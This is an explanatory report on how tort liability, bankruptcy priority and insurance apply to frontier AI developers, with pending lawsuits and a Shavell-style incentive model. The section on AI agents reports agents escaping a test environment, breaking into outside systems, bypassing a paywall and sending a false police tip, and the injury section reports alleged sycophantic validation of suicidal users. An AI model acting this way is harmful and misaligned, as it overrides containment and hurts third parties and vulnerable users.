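# Liability, insurance and investment in frontier AI developers, and what a very large court judgment could do to the sector

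## What happens when a company owes more than it can pay?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can be liable for harm they cause to others. American law sets no general maximum on what such a company can owe, but the company can pay only from its own property and its insurance. Its shareholders can lose their stakes but do not owe its debts. If a loss exceeds the company's property and insurance combined, victims or taxpayers bear the rest.

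The prospect of heavy liability may therefore lead a company to develop less, or to develop more safely. Or the company may carry on much as before and leave part of the loss to others. Most of the evidence on which effect prevails comes from older industries, such as vaccines, light aircraft, oil wells, asbestos and nuclear power. To interpret that evidence, readers need to know how an injury becomes a debt, who has to pay it, and in what order creditors collect when there isn't enough money for all of them.

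### How an injury becomes a debt

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order the wrongdoer to compensate the victim. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists at least three purposes of tort law: compensating injured people, deterring harmful conduct and punishing it. Most American tort law is state law, and judges developed much of it case by case.

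The most common tort is negligence, under which a defendant is liable only if it took too little care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the claimant suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have anticipated harm of that sort. An employer is also liable for its staff's negligence at work, so a company can owe damages for one engineer's mistake. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost revenue. That restriction matters for software, whose failures can cost a business a great deal without injuring anyone or damaging property.

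Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm however careful it was. The main example is product liability. A person injured by a defective product must show that a commercial seller sold it, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. One justification, as the Congressional Research Service notes, is that a business can often bear or insure such a loss more easily than a consumer can. If a manufacturer inspects its goods as thoroughly as any reasonable firm would, but a faulty unit slips through and injures a customer, the manufacturer is strictly liable even though the customer would lose a negligence claim. Strict liability is closer to negligence when the claim concerns a product's design, because many courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

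A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover medical bills, lost earnings and damaged property, and can also cover pain and suffering. If the defendant behaved especially badly, the court may add punitive damages to punish and deter such conduct.

The law limits some kinds of damages but sets no general ceiling on what a company can owe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), legal changes from the 1960s onwards made it much easier to recover damages for injuries from defective products, and from the 1980s many states passed laws that cut recovery back. These laws vary by state, but they typically restrict awards for pain and suffering, or punitive damages, and don't limit compensation for medical costs and lost earnings. The Supreme Court also held in 2003 that punitive damages must be reasonable and proportionate to the harm. A company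 that causes $10 billion of provable medical costs and property damage can still owe the full $10 billion, which is what lawyers mean by uncapped liability.

### Limited liability and its exceptions

A company is a legal person separate from its owners, with its own property and debts. An investor who paid $1 million for shares can lose the full amount, but the company's creditors cannot pursue the investor's house or savings. The same rule protects a parent company, because it is a shareholder of its subsidiary. A corporate group can therefore place a risky business in a subsidiary with little property and protect its other wealth from that subsidiary's creditors.

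Limited liability does not always protect a company's owners. In rare cases, courts disregard the separation between a company and its owners, typically because the owners stripped the company of money or ran it as an extension of themselves. Limited liability also does not protect anyone who personally committed the tort, so a victim may have a direct claim against an executive, or against a parent company that took part in the wrongful decision. Such claims can survive the company's insolvency. The Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) summarises a 2024 Supreme Court decision that a reorganisation plan cannot release claims against people or companies that are not themselves in bankruptcy unless the claimants consent or Congress has specifically authorised the release.

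### The order of payment

A company that cannot pay its debts can enter bankruptcy, the American court procedure for insolvency. The filing stops most creditors from suing or seizing property on their own. Without that pause, creditors would race to collect first and could break up a business worth more whole than in pieces. A company's going-concern value is its worth as an operating business, as distinct from the cash and property it holds. Bankruptcy can lead to liquidation, in which a trustee sells what the company owns and distributes the money, or to reorganisation, in which the business continues and creditors receive some mixture of cash, new debt and shares.

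In both cases creditors are paid in order of priority. Secured lenders, who have taken specific property as collateral, come first because they must receive the proceeds of that collateral, as the Supreme Court explained in *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding* (2017). A lender's claim is secured only up to the collateral's value. If a bank lent $1 billion against equipment that now sells for $700 million, it collects the $700 million ahead of everyone else and joins the unsecured creditors for the remaining $300 million.

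For the money left over in a liquidation, the U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate* fixes the following order, here without its special rules for late claims:

1. Priority claims. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* lists them, and for a company the important ones are the costs of the bankruptcy itself, recent wages up to a fixed sum per worker, and certain taxes.
2. Ordinary unsecured claims. Suppliers, holders of unsecured bonds and almost all tort victims belong here.
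3. Fines and punitive damages, so far as they do not compensate for an actual financial loss.
4. Interest that has built up on all these claims since the bankruptcy began.
5. The company itself, which in practice means its shareholders.

Each class of creditors collects in full before the next receives anything. If the money runs out within a class, its members share what is left in proportion to their claims. For example, if there is enough to pay 20% of each claim, a victim owed $2 million receives $400,000 and a supplier in the same class owed $1 million receives $200,000.

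The exceptions for injured people are few and narrow. The U.S. Code gives priority to claims for death or injury from drunken or drugged driving. Its provision on railway reorganisations, *Priority claims*, treats injuries from a railway's operation as an expense of the bankruptcy, which puts them much higher in the order of payment. No comparable exception exists for people injured by software.

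Insolvency scholars dispute this ranking. *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency* (Casey and Gurrea-Martinez, 2026) reports that most countries treat tort victims as ordinary unsecured creditors, though Spain gives them priority. A bank that sees a borrower taking risks can demand collateral or charge more interest, but a person whom the borrower will injure next year has no chance to bargain. The paper reviews a critique of secured lending by Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, who concluded that collateral lets a company and its lender increase their joint share at the expense of creditors who cannot adjust their terms. Combined with limited liability, this encourages firms to take too few precautions.

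Defenders of secured lending reply that it makes credit cheaper and more plentiful, which keeps some companies solvent and so helps their victims too. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez concede that whether the gains outweigh the losses is an empirical question without a clear answer. They also point out that American courts award injured people far more than courts elsewhere do. Unsecured creditors divide what is left in proportion to their claims, so a larger award brings a larger share, which partly makes up for the victims' low rank among creditors.

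### How a large company's liability insurance works

Insurance lets a company pay claims with money beyond its own. A large company's brokers usually arrange its insurance in layers, commonly called a tower, rather than as a single policy from one insurer. The company pays the first part of each claim itself, called the retention. A primary insurer covers the next part up to its policy limit, the most it will pay under the policy. Excess insurers cover successive layers above that, each paying only once the layers below are used up. Several insurers often share a layer.

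Suppose a hypothetical company has $500 million of insurance cover and pays the first $10 million of any claim itself. A primary insurer pays the next $40 million, a second insurer pays the next $100 million, and six more insurers share a top layer of $360 million, at up to $60 million each. A $200 million claim would cost the company $10 million, the primary insurer $40 million, the second insurer $100 million and the other six about $8.3 million each. A $10 billion claim would exhaust every layer, and the company would also owe everything above $510 million.

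The headline figure for a company's insurance can overstate the money available to victims. Many policies set one limit for each event and another for the whole policy year, so claims early in the year can leave little cover for later ones. Under some policies, legal costs also reduce the limit. Insurers and companies litigate over whether thousands of injuries from one defect count as one event or as thousands, since the answer decides how many retentions the company pays and how many limits it can draw on. Some large groups insure partly through a captive, an insurance company owned by the group. Unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers, its payouts come from the group's own money.

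Exclusions, the clauses that remove a kind of loss from cover, narrow the programme further. Standard liability policies exclude harm that the company intended or expected, and commonly exclude war, pollution and nuclear accidents. Several states forbid insurers to pay punitive damages on the reasoning that the damages would not punish a policyholder whose insurer paid them. General liability policies mainly cover bodily injury and property damage, while technology and cyber policies mainly cover financial losses from failed services and stolen data. A loss that fits none of the company's policies can leave it without cover, even if its total limits are high.

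Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers. One of the six insurers in the top layer might keep $15 million of its $60 million share and pass on the other $45 million to a reinsurer. It must still pay the company the full $60 million, even if the reinsurer fails. Reinsurance lets an insurer offer a higher limit than it would be willing to carry alone. Insurers still restrict how much they risk on any one company, partly because a single cause can produce losses for many policyholders at once.

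Directors' and officers' insurance is a separate programme. It pays legal costs and settlements when a company's managers are accused of running it badly, for instance when shareholders sue because an accident has lowered the share price. It can also reimburse the company for paying these costs on its managers' behalf, and it often covers the company itself in suits over its securities. These policies normally exclude bodily injury and property damage, so a company with $500 million of liability cover and $200 million of directors' and officers' cover would normally have at most $500 million of insurance for accident victims, not $700 million.

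### A loss of $10 billion

Suppose the invented company has $3 billion in assets and no debts. Its product causes $10 billion of injuries and property damage, and a court holds it liable for the whole sum. Its insurers pay the full $0.5 billion they owe. The company sells all its assets for $3 billion, and its shareholders lose that amount. Victims receive $3.5 billion, or 35 cents for each dollar of harm, and bear the other $6.5 billion themselves.

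Most companies have other debts. Suppose this one also owes $1 billion to secured lenders and $0.5 billion to suppliers and other unsecured creditors, and the bankruptcy costs $0.2 billion in professional fees. The secured lenders and the professionals are paid first, which leaves $1.8 billion for the unsecured creditors, including the victims. Insurance money usually goes only to the victims, who are still owed $9.5 billion after receiving it. With the other creditors' $0.5 billion, unsecured claims total $10 billion, so each creditor in this group gets 18 cents on the dollar. Including the insurance, the victims receive $2.21 billion, or about 22 cents for each dollar of harm.

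The government has no automatic duty to pay what the company cannot, but it bears some of the loss anyway through public hospitals, disability benefits and disaster relief. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case where this spending covers $2 billion of the victims' losses and the government does not try to recover the money.

| Who bears the loss ($ billion) | No debts | With debts | With debts and public help |
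|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shareholders | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Secured lenders | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other unsecured creditors | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Victims | 6.50 | 7.79 | 5.79 |
| The state | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Total | 10.00 | 10.20 | 10.20 |

The totals with debts exceed $10 billion because the bankruptcy itself costs $0.2 billion. Borrowing halves the shareholders' loss because they had only $1.5 billion of their own money in the company. The secured lenders lose nothing. Adding a punitive award of $5 billion would not change any figure in the table, because in a liquidation it ranks behind compensation, which the company already cannot pay in full.

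Victims could recover much more if the company is worth more as a going concern than its assets would fetch if sold separately. If the debt-free company's assets would fetch $3 billion separately but the operating business is worth $8 billion, a reorganisation could transfer the business to the victims as shares, reducing their uncompensated loss from $6.5 billion to $1.5 billion. The $8 billion value depends on customers and staff staying with a company that has just caused a disaster.

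Once the harm exceeds what the company can pay, by contrast, its size makes no difference to the owners. If the debt-free company had caused $100 billion of harm instead of $10 billion, its insurers would still have paid $0.5 billion and its shareholders would still have lost $3 billion, but the loss left to victims and the state would have risen from $6.5 billion to $96.5 billion. A precaution that could only reduce the harm from $100 billion to $10 billion would therefore save the public $90 billion and the shareholders nothing.

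## What claims do AI developers face now?

At the end of 2026, copyright owners, injured users, bereaved families, state governments and advocacy groups were all suing frontier developers. The size of a possible judgment depends more on the rules for calculating damages than on how serious the allegation is. A copyright owner can claim a set amount for every work copied, while a family whose child has died can claim only for that death.

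| Parties | Legal basis | How the money is counted | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors v. Anthropic | Copyright | Per work | Settled for $1.5 billion; final approval in July 2026 |
| Music publishers v. Anthropic | Copyright; removal of copyright information | Per work and per removal | Preliminary |
| News publishers and others v. OpenAI | Copyright; removal of copyright information | Per work and per removal | Awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November 2026 |
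| Users and families v. OpenAI | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Each claimant's own loss | Coordinated in California since February 2026 |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Consumer protection, public nuisance | Penalties, damages and profits | Filed in October 2026 |
| Four nonprofits v. five developers | Unfair competition | No damages sought | Filed on 12 November 2026 |

### Copyright and the $1.5 billion settlement

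American copyright law lets an owner who registered a work in time ask for statutory damages, which the court sets for each work without requiring proof of loss. The range is $750 to $30,000 a work, or up to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. A separate provision protects copyright management information, meaning the titles, author names and notices attached to a work, and allows $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. Developers train models on millions of texts, so even the lowest rate can produce a large total. The figures below multiply works by rates, assuming that every work qualifies and that the developer loses on all of them.

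| Suit | Works | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors suing Anthropic separately | about 500 | $0.4 million | $15 million | $75 million |
| Authors' class action against Anthropic | about 482,000 | $0.4 billion | $14.5 billion | $72 billion |
| Publishers against OpenAI | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $324 billion | $1.6 trillion |

Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in 2024 over the training of its chatbot, Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that Anthropic had infringed by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library. A trial on damages was due that December. According to The Straits Times' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.9 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars), potential damages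 ran into the hundreds of billions of US dollars. That estimate implies far more works than the 482,000 covered by the settlement, for which damages at the maximum rate would come to $72 billion.

Anthropic settled a copyright suit over pirated books for $1.5 billion before trial. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book, four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum. The plaintiffs had already won several important rulings, which lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* thought gave them unusual leverage. Another lawyer, Tod Cohen, called the deal a partial victory for Anthropic because it cost less than 1% of the company's valuation and left its models intact. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but the deal covers only the listed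 works, as Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) explains.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement on 20 July 2026, rejecting objections that the sum was too small. Anthropic paid $300 million during 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion on 30 June 2026, according to its share-listing documents, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* summarises.

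It is disputed whether Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in 2025 deters anyone. Sony Music Publishing, in its *Complaint* (2026), calls the payment a cost of doing business for a company that it says is worth $2 trillion. At that valuation, the settlement is less than a tenth of 1% of the company's worth. As a plaintiff, Sony has a reason to play down the figure, and it compares a 2025 payment with a much later valuation. But fixed sums per work do have a weakness, because they don't grow with the defendant. If investors' valuation was right, a payment that would have hurt Anthropic in 2025 was easily affordable a year later.

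Sony and Warner Chappell say Anthropic copied tens of thousands of musical compositions. They seek up to $150,000 for each work and up to $25,000 for each removal of copyright information, according to Business Standard's *Sony Music, Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over copyright infringement*. At the maximum rate, 20,000 compositions alone would come to $3 billion. The publishers and more than 100 authors who left the books settlement are also suing two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. The authors allege that Mann personally downloaded at least five million books, according to their announcement, EIN Presswire's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026). Limited liability would not protect either man if a court found that he had personally infringed.

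The claims against OpenAI are more numerous and less settled in law. Publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and in November were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide issues without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI maintains that training is fair use and quotes briefs from the US government and others in support. If OpenAI wins on that point, most of the total in the table disappears. In a related case, a federal appeals court on 4 December revived a claim that OpenAI stripped copyright information from thousands of news articles. The ruling, announced by the plaintiff, Raw Story (2026), lets the publisher amend its complaint but does not decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

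A very large demand can also fail before anyone examines its merits. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it for $150 billion, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable founding agreement. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and he promised to appeal, according to Metz and Rocha in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead*.

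### Deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

The best-known injury suit concerns Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16. His parents sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI blames his misuse of the product and says that ChatGPT pointed him towards help more than 100 times, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

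In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including Raine's, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination places the suits before one judge for all purposes, including trial, while each claimant keeps a separate claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion for coordination, which discussed eight of the cases. Of those eight, five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four relied on negligence per se. This rule lets claimants prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a law meant to prevent that kind of harm, in these cases California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

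In October 2026, the family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, sued OpenAI. Two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, sued at the same time, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT had made them psychotic. Their lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), expected all three cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

In some suits the victim was not the person using the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, and both estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the suit by Adams's estate in a state court was not enough reason to throw out the suit by Soelberg's estate. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused her death is a different question from whether it caused his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked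 murder-suicide*. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat in the accused gunman's messages.

The total liability from these claims depends on how many people win them. If 100 families each won $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, OpenAI would owe $1 billion, less than Anthropic is paying to settle claims over books. The maximum number of claimants is hard to estimate. Hindustan Times reports that, in OpenAI's 2025 data, 0.15% of users in any week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1.35 million people if the service has 900 million users. Only a small share of them will come to harm, and fewer still could prove that ChatGPT caused it.

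### Suits by states and nonprofits

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the eight accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as public health. They want civil penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, and court orders changing how ChatGPT works.

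A state can sometimes recover more than its injured residents could. Consumer protection laws commonly set a penalty for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as one violation. If the penalty were $10,000, for example, the total would be $1 million if the court counted 100 misleading advertisements, but $1 billion if it counted 100,000 misled households. A state that relies on misleading statements to the public also does not have to prove what happened in each family's conversations. If OpenAI became insolvent, however, most such penalties would rank behind victims' compensation.

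Some of the states' demands concern AI development itself. Arkansas wants advanced testing and self-improving models limited until OpenAI adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve them.

On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX Super Intelligence in San Francisco. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes the suit as an attempt to block the companies' development of AI models. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant ask a court to stop an unlawful or unfair business practice but does not provide damages. The claimant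 must itself have lost money or property, which may be hard for advocacy groups to show.

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could restrict development before any catastrophe occurred, and it does not depend on whether the defendant could pay for one. The nonprofits seeking an injunction rely heavily on the executives' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. Such statements could also help injured people in later damages suits, because a company that has publicly predicted a kind of harm will struggle to call it unforeseeable.

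### What injured people have to prove

A product liability claimant has to show that a chatbot is a product and that its design was defective. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". If a court accepts that description, the product liability claims fail, though negligence claims could continue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about another company's chatbot, a federal judge let claims over the design go forward in May 2025. Lawyers disagree about whether that ruling treated the chatbot as a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says it did where the claims concern design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defendants' side, says the question remained open. The parties then settled, so no jury decided the question.

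Claimants in the ChatGPT cases say its design is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users to please them. They could argue that a safer design would have ended dangerous conversations or alerted a parent. To prove negligence, they would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested more thoroughly or added such safeguards. Some courts also require physical injury. In December 2025, a federal judge applying New York law dismissed claims that a gambling company's design had caused addiction, according to Mondaq. A family that has lost a child meets the physical injury requirement, but a user who alleges only distress or delusions may not.

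Causation will often be harder to prove than defect. When a user takes his own life or somebody else's, his choice comes between the chatbot's words and the death, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold a defendant responsible for what follows such a choice. They make exceptions when the act was foreseeable and the defendant had a duty to guard against it. A user's misuse therefore does not automatically excuse the developer. A court would ask whether the developer should have expected the misuse and whether the missing safeguard would have changed the outcome. In many states the jury can also divide the fault. If it assessed a family's loss at $10 million and placed 30% of the blame on the user, the developer would owe $7 million.

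OpenAI says ChatGPT referred the user to help more than 100 times. This is evidence that the safeguards worked as intended, but also that ChatGPT repeatedly detected that he was suicidal and kept talking to him.

### Section 230

For three decades, American internet companies have relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user libels someone on a social network, the victim can sue the user but usually not the network.

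A chatbot's reply fits this rule poorly. The protection covers only information provided by someone else, and the Act counts anyone even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it. When ChatGPT composes a paragraph that no person wrote, OpenAI looks more like the author than the host. A developer could argue that the model only rearranges other people's writing at a user's request, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. That argument is stronger for a quoted passage than for months of personalised conversation. The National Law Review says the defence is highly unlikely to succeed.

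Claimants can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design rather than its content. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child who used their services, and the judge upheld the verdict on 9 June 2026. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the child regardless of the content shown. Meta expects to win on appeal. Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot, whose design affects people mainly through the text it produces. AI developers may therefore have a defence under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The judge in *Garcia* declined to decide at that stage whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

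### AI agents and purely financial losses

The incidents closest to the disasters that developers warn about have involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The nonprofits' complaint cites press reports that OpenAI's agents also tried to enter the systems of a university library in New Mexico and gained access to an Australian government health database. It also cites reports that Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall on Georgia's vote data. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that one state's complaint already refers to "cyberhacking agents".

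Any of these organisations might have a claim, though an intrusion alone does not establish one. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so a claimant would probably have to show that the developer's own staff were careless in containing or monitoring the agents. Federal law allows some victims of computer intrusion to sue, but only if the access was intentional, and it is unclear whose intention counts when no person told the agent to break in.

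The larger obstacle is that the loss is purely economic. A company that suffers a break-in typically pays investigators, loses sales while its systems are down and may lose customers, but nobody is hurt and nothing is physically damaged. Courts often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence because they worry that one mistake could make a defendant liable to an almost unlimited number of people. When a storage site in Los Angeles leaked gas for months, nearby businesses sued for lost income. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected the negligence claims of those that had suffered no injury or property damage.

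The rule has exceptions, such as fraud and some relationships in which one party relies on another's care. A developer's customers can sue under their contracts, but software contracts usually cap what the supplier owes. If an AI agent disabled a payment network for a day and 100,000 shops each lost $5,000 of profit, their combined loss would be $500 million, and most of them would probably recover nothing from the developer.

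### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It removes some of the difficulties that American claimants face. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. Older models remain under the previous law, but a substantial modification, including one made through an update, brings a model under the new law.

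Liability is strict, but an injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can try to rebut either presumption. These rules matter for AI because the developer's records usually contain the best evidence of why a model behaved as it did.

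Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm also does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim. If a hacker exploits a weakness that made the product defective, the developer owes full compensation but can try to recover some of it from the hacker. In most of the EU, developers can still avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

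Since 1985, member states have had the option of capping a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more. The directive abolishes that option, but only individuals can sue under it, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. A hospital whose systems fail, or a shop that loses a day's trade, must rely on national law instead.

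### How far present claims are from a catastrophe

None of the pending American suits resembles a damages claim for catastrophic harm, meaning harm from a single event or cause that exceeds a developer's insurance and threatens its solvency. The copyright claims involve the most comparable sums, but they concern the company's own deliberate copying, and they are so large because a statutory rate is multiplied by millions of works. The injury suits are the most similar type of claim, but each concerns one or a few people. A claim for a catastrophe would combine the hardest parts of several present cases: a criminal who misused the model, a disputed causal link and losses that are mostly financial.

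Suppose an attacker uses a developer's model to black out several American states, causing $4 billion of harm from deaths and injuries, $6 billion of property damage and $90 billion of lost business. Ordinary negligence law might exclude most of the lost business. If it excluded all of it, $10 billion would remain. In a state where each wrongdoer pays only for its own share of the fault, if a jury placed 80% of the blame on the attacker, the developer would owe $2 billion, or 2% of the total harm. The attacker would owe the other $8 billion and almost certainly could not pay it. If the model had caused the same blackout without an attacker, the developer could owe the whole $10 billion. In either case, the businesses and their own insurers would bear the $90 billion of lost business, however much money the developer had.

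## How does possible liability change what a developer does and what investors will fund?

In economists' standard model of liability, a company's owners would want the same precautions as everyone else if they had to pay for all the harm the company caused. Owners who can lose only part of that sum want fewer precautions, and they also approve projects that cost the public more than the projects are worth.

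### The standard model

Let x be what a developer spends on precautions in a year. Let p(x) be the probability of an accident that year, which falls as x rises, and let L be the harm if the accident happens. The cost to society is the spending on precautions plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)L

Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion counts as $1 billion. The best level of precaution minimizes the sum of expected harm and spending on precaution. Up to that level, each extra dollar spent on precaution removes more than a dollar of expected harm.

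The owners add up a different total. Let W be everything they can lose. Under strict liability, they minimise

x + p(x) · min(L, W)

where min(L, W) means the smaller of the two sums. The legal economist Steven Shavell worked out what follows from this limit. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the original analysis, and Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, used the formula above.

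If W is at least as large as L, the owners' total equals society's and they choose the best level of precaution. If W is smaller, every reduction in risk is worth less to them than to society. Suppose W is 15% of L. At the level that is best for society, the last dollar of precaution prevents a dollar of expected harm but saves the owners only 15 cents, so they stop spending before they reach that level. They spend less as W falls, and may spend nothing if W is very small.

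The same limit also affects which projects owners take on. Let b be the profit from a project before the cost of precautions and accidents. If nobody else benefits from the project, it is worth doing for society only when b exceeds x + p(x)L, but the owners go ahead whenever b exceeds x + p(x)W. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets. It may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company itself can lose no more than $100 million.

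### A worked example

Suppose that a developer's owners can lose at most $150 billion, and that each year there is a 0.1% chance of an accident causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. It would reduce society's expected harm by $500 million a year (0.05% of $1 trillion), more than twice its price. But it would reduce the owners' expected loss by only $75 million (0.05% of $150 billion), so they would not pay for it. If they could lose the full $1 trillion, their expected loss would fall by $500 million and they would pay. Under strict liability, the precaution pays for itself once they have $400 billion at stake.

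Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing. If a court accepts this precaution as enough, taking it therefore saves the owners their whole expected payment of 0.1% of W. Under strict liability, it saves them only half as much, or 0.05% of W.

| What the owners can lose | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Do they spend the $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
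| $150 billion | $75 million | $150 million | No |
| $250 billion | $125 million | $250 million | Only under negligence |
| $500 billion | $250 million | $500 million | Yes |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $1 billion | Yes |

Shavell concluded that a negligence rule gives owners with limited assets a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. This advantage shrinks if courts can tell which accidents the precaution would have prevented, because a careless developer then owes damages only for those. A negligence rule also does little to limit scale. A developer that takes the precaution pays nothing towards the remaining $500 million a year of expected harm, so its owners have no reason to consider that harm when deciding how much to build.

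Under strict liability, owners with $150 billion at stake take some of the harm into account, but too little. Suppose the project earns them $400 million a year and benefits nobody else. They subtract $150 million a year for the risk of an accident, still expect a profit, and go ahead without the precaution. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society loses $600 million a year. Even with the precaution, the project would cost society $700 million a year, more than the $400 million it earns.

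The owners also have little reason to buy full insurance. Priced at the expected harm, it would cost $1 billion a year, and $850 million of that would pay for losses they would otherwise leave to victims. Shavell found that owners who care only about their average return buy no cover when their assets are smaller than the harm. If they insured fully and the insurer could check their precautions, spending the $200 million would cut their premium by $500 million.

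None of this applies when the owners can pay a claim in full. Owners with $150 billion at stake have the same incentive as society to prevent a $10 billion accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore treats limited assets as a problem for wealthy firms only in large catastrophes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also points out that liability matters less when the victims are customers, since they can refuse to buy a product they know is dangerous. People harmed by someone else's use of a model can't protect themselves this way.

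### What the owners can lose

A company's market value is a better measure of W than the cash in its bank account. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in cash but is worth $500 billion as a going concern. Its owners would rather pay a $100 billion judgment, by selling new shares if necessary, than surrender the business. In the model in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997), a company therefore files for bankruptcy only when the damages exceed its market value. With $500 billion at stake instead of $20 billion, the precaution in the example saves the owners $250 million a year instead of $10 million, so they buy it.

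But the accident itself can destroy going-concern value. Suppose customers leave and regulators close some services, cutting the company's worth from $500 billion to $150 billion before any court rules. The owners lose that $350 billion with or without liability, and the prospect of losing it makes the precaution worth $175 million a year to them, slightly less than its price. Liability threatens the remaining $150 billion, which adds $75 million a year and makes the precaution worth buying. The owners have as strong an incentive as if the business had kept its value, but the victims can collect at most $150 billion, not $500 billion.

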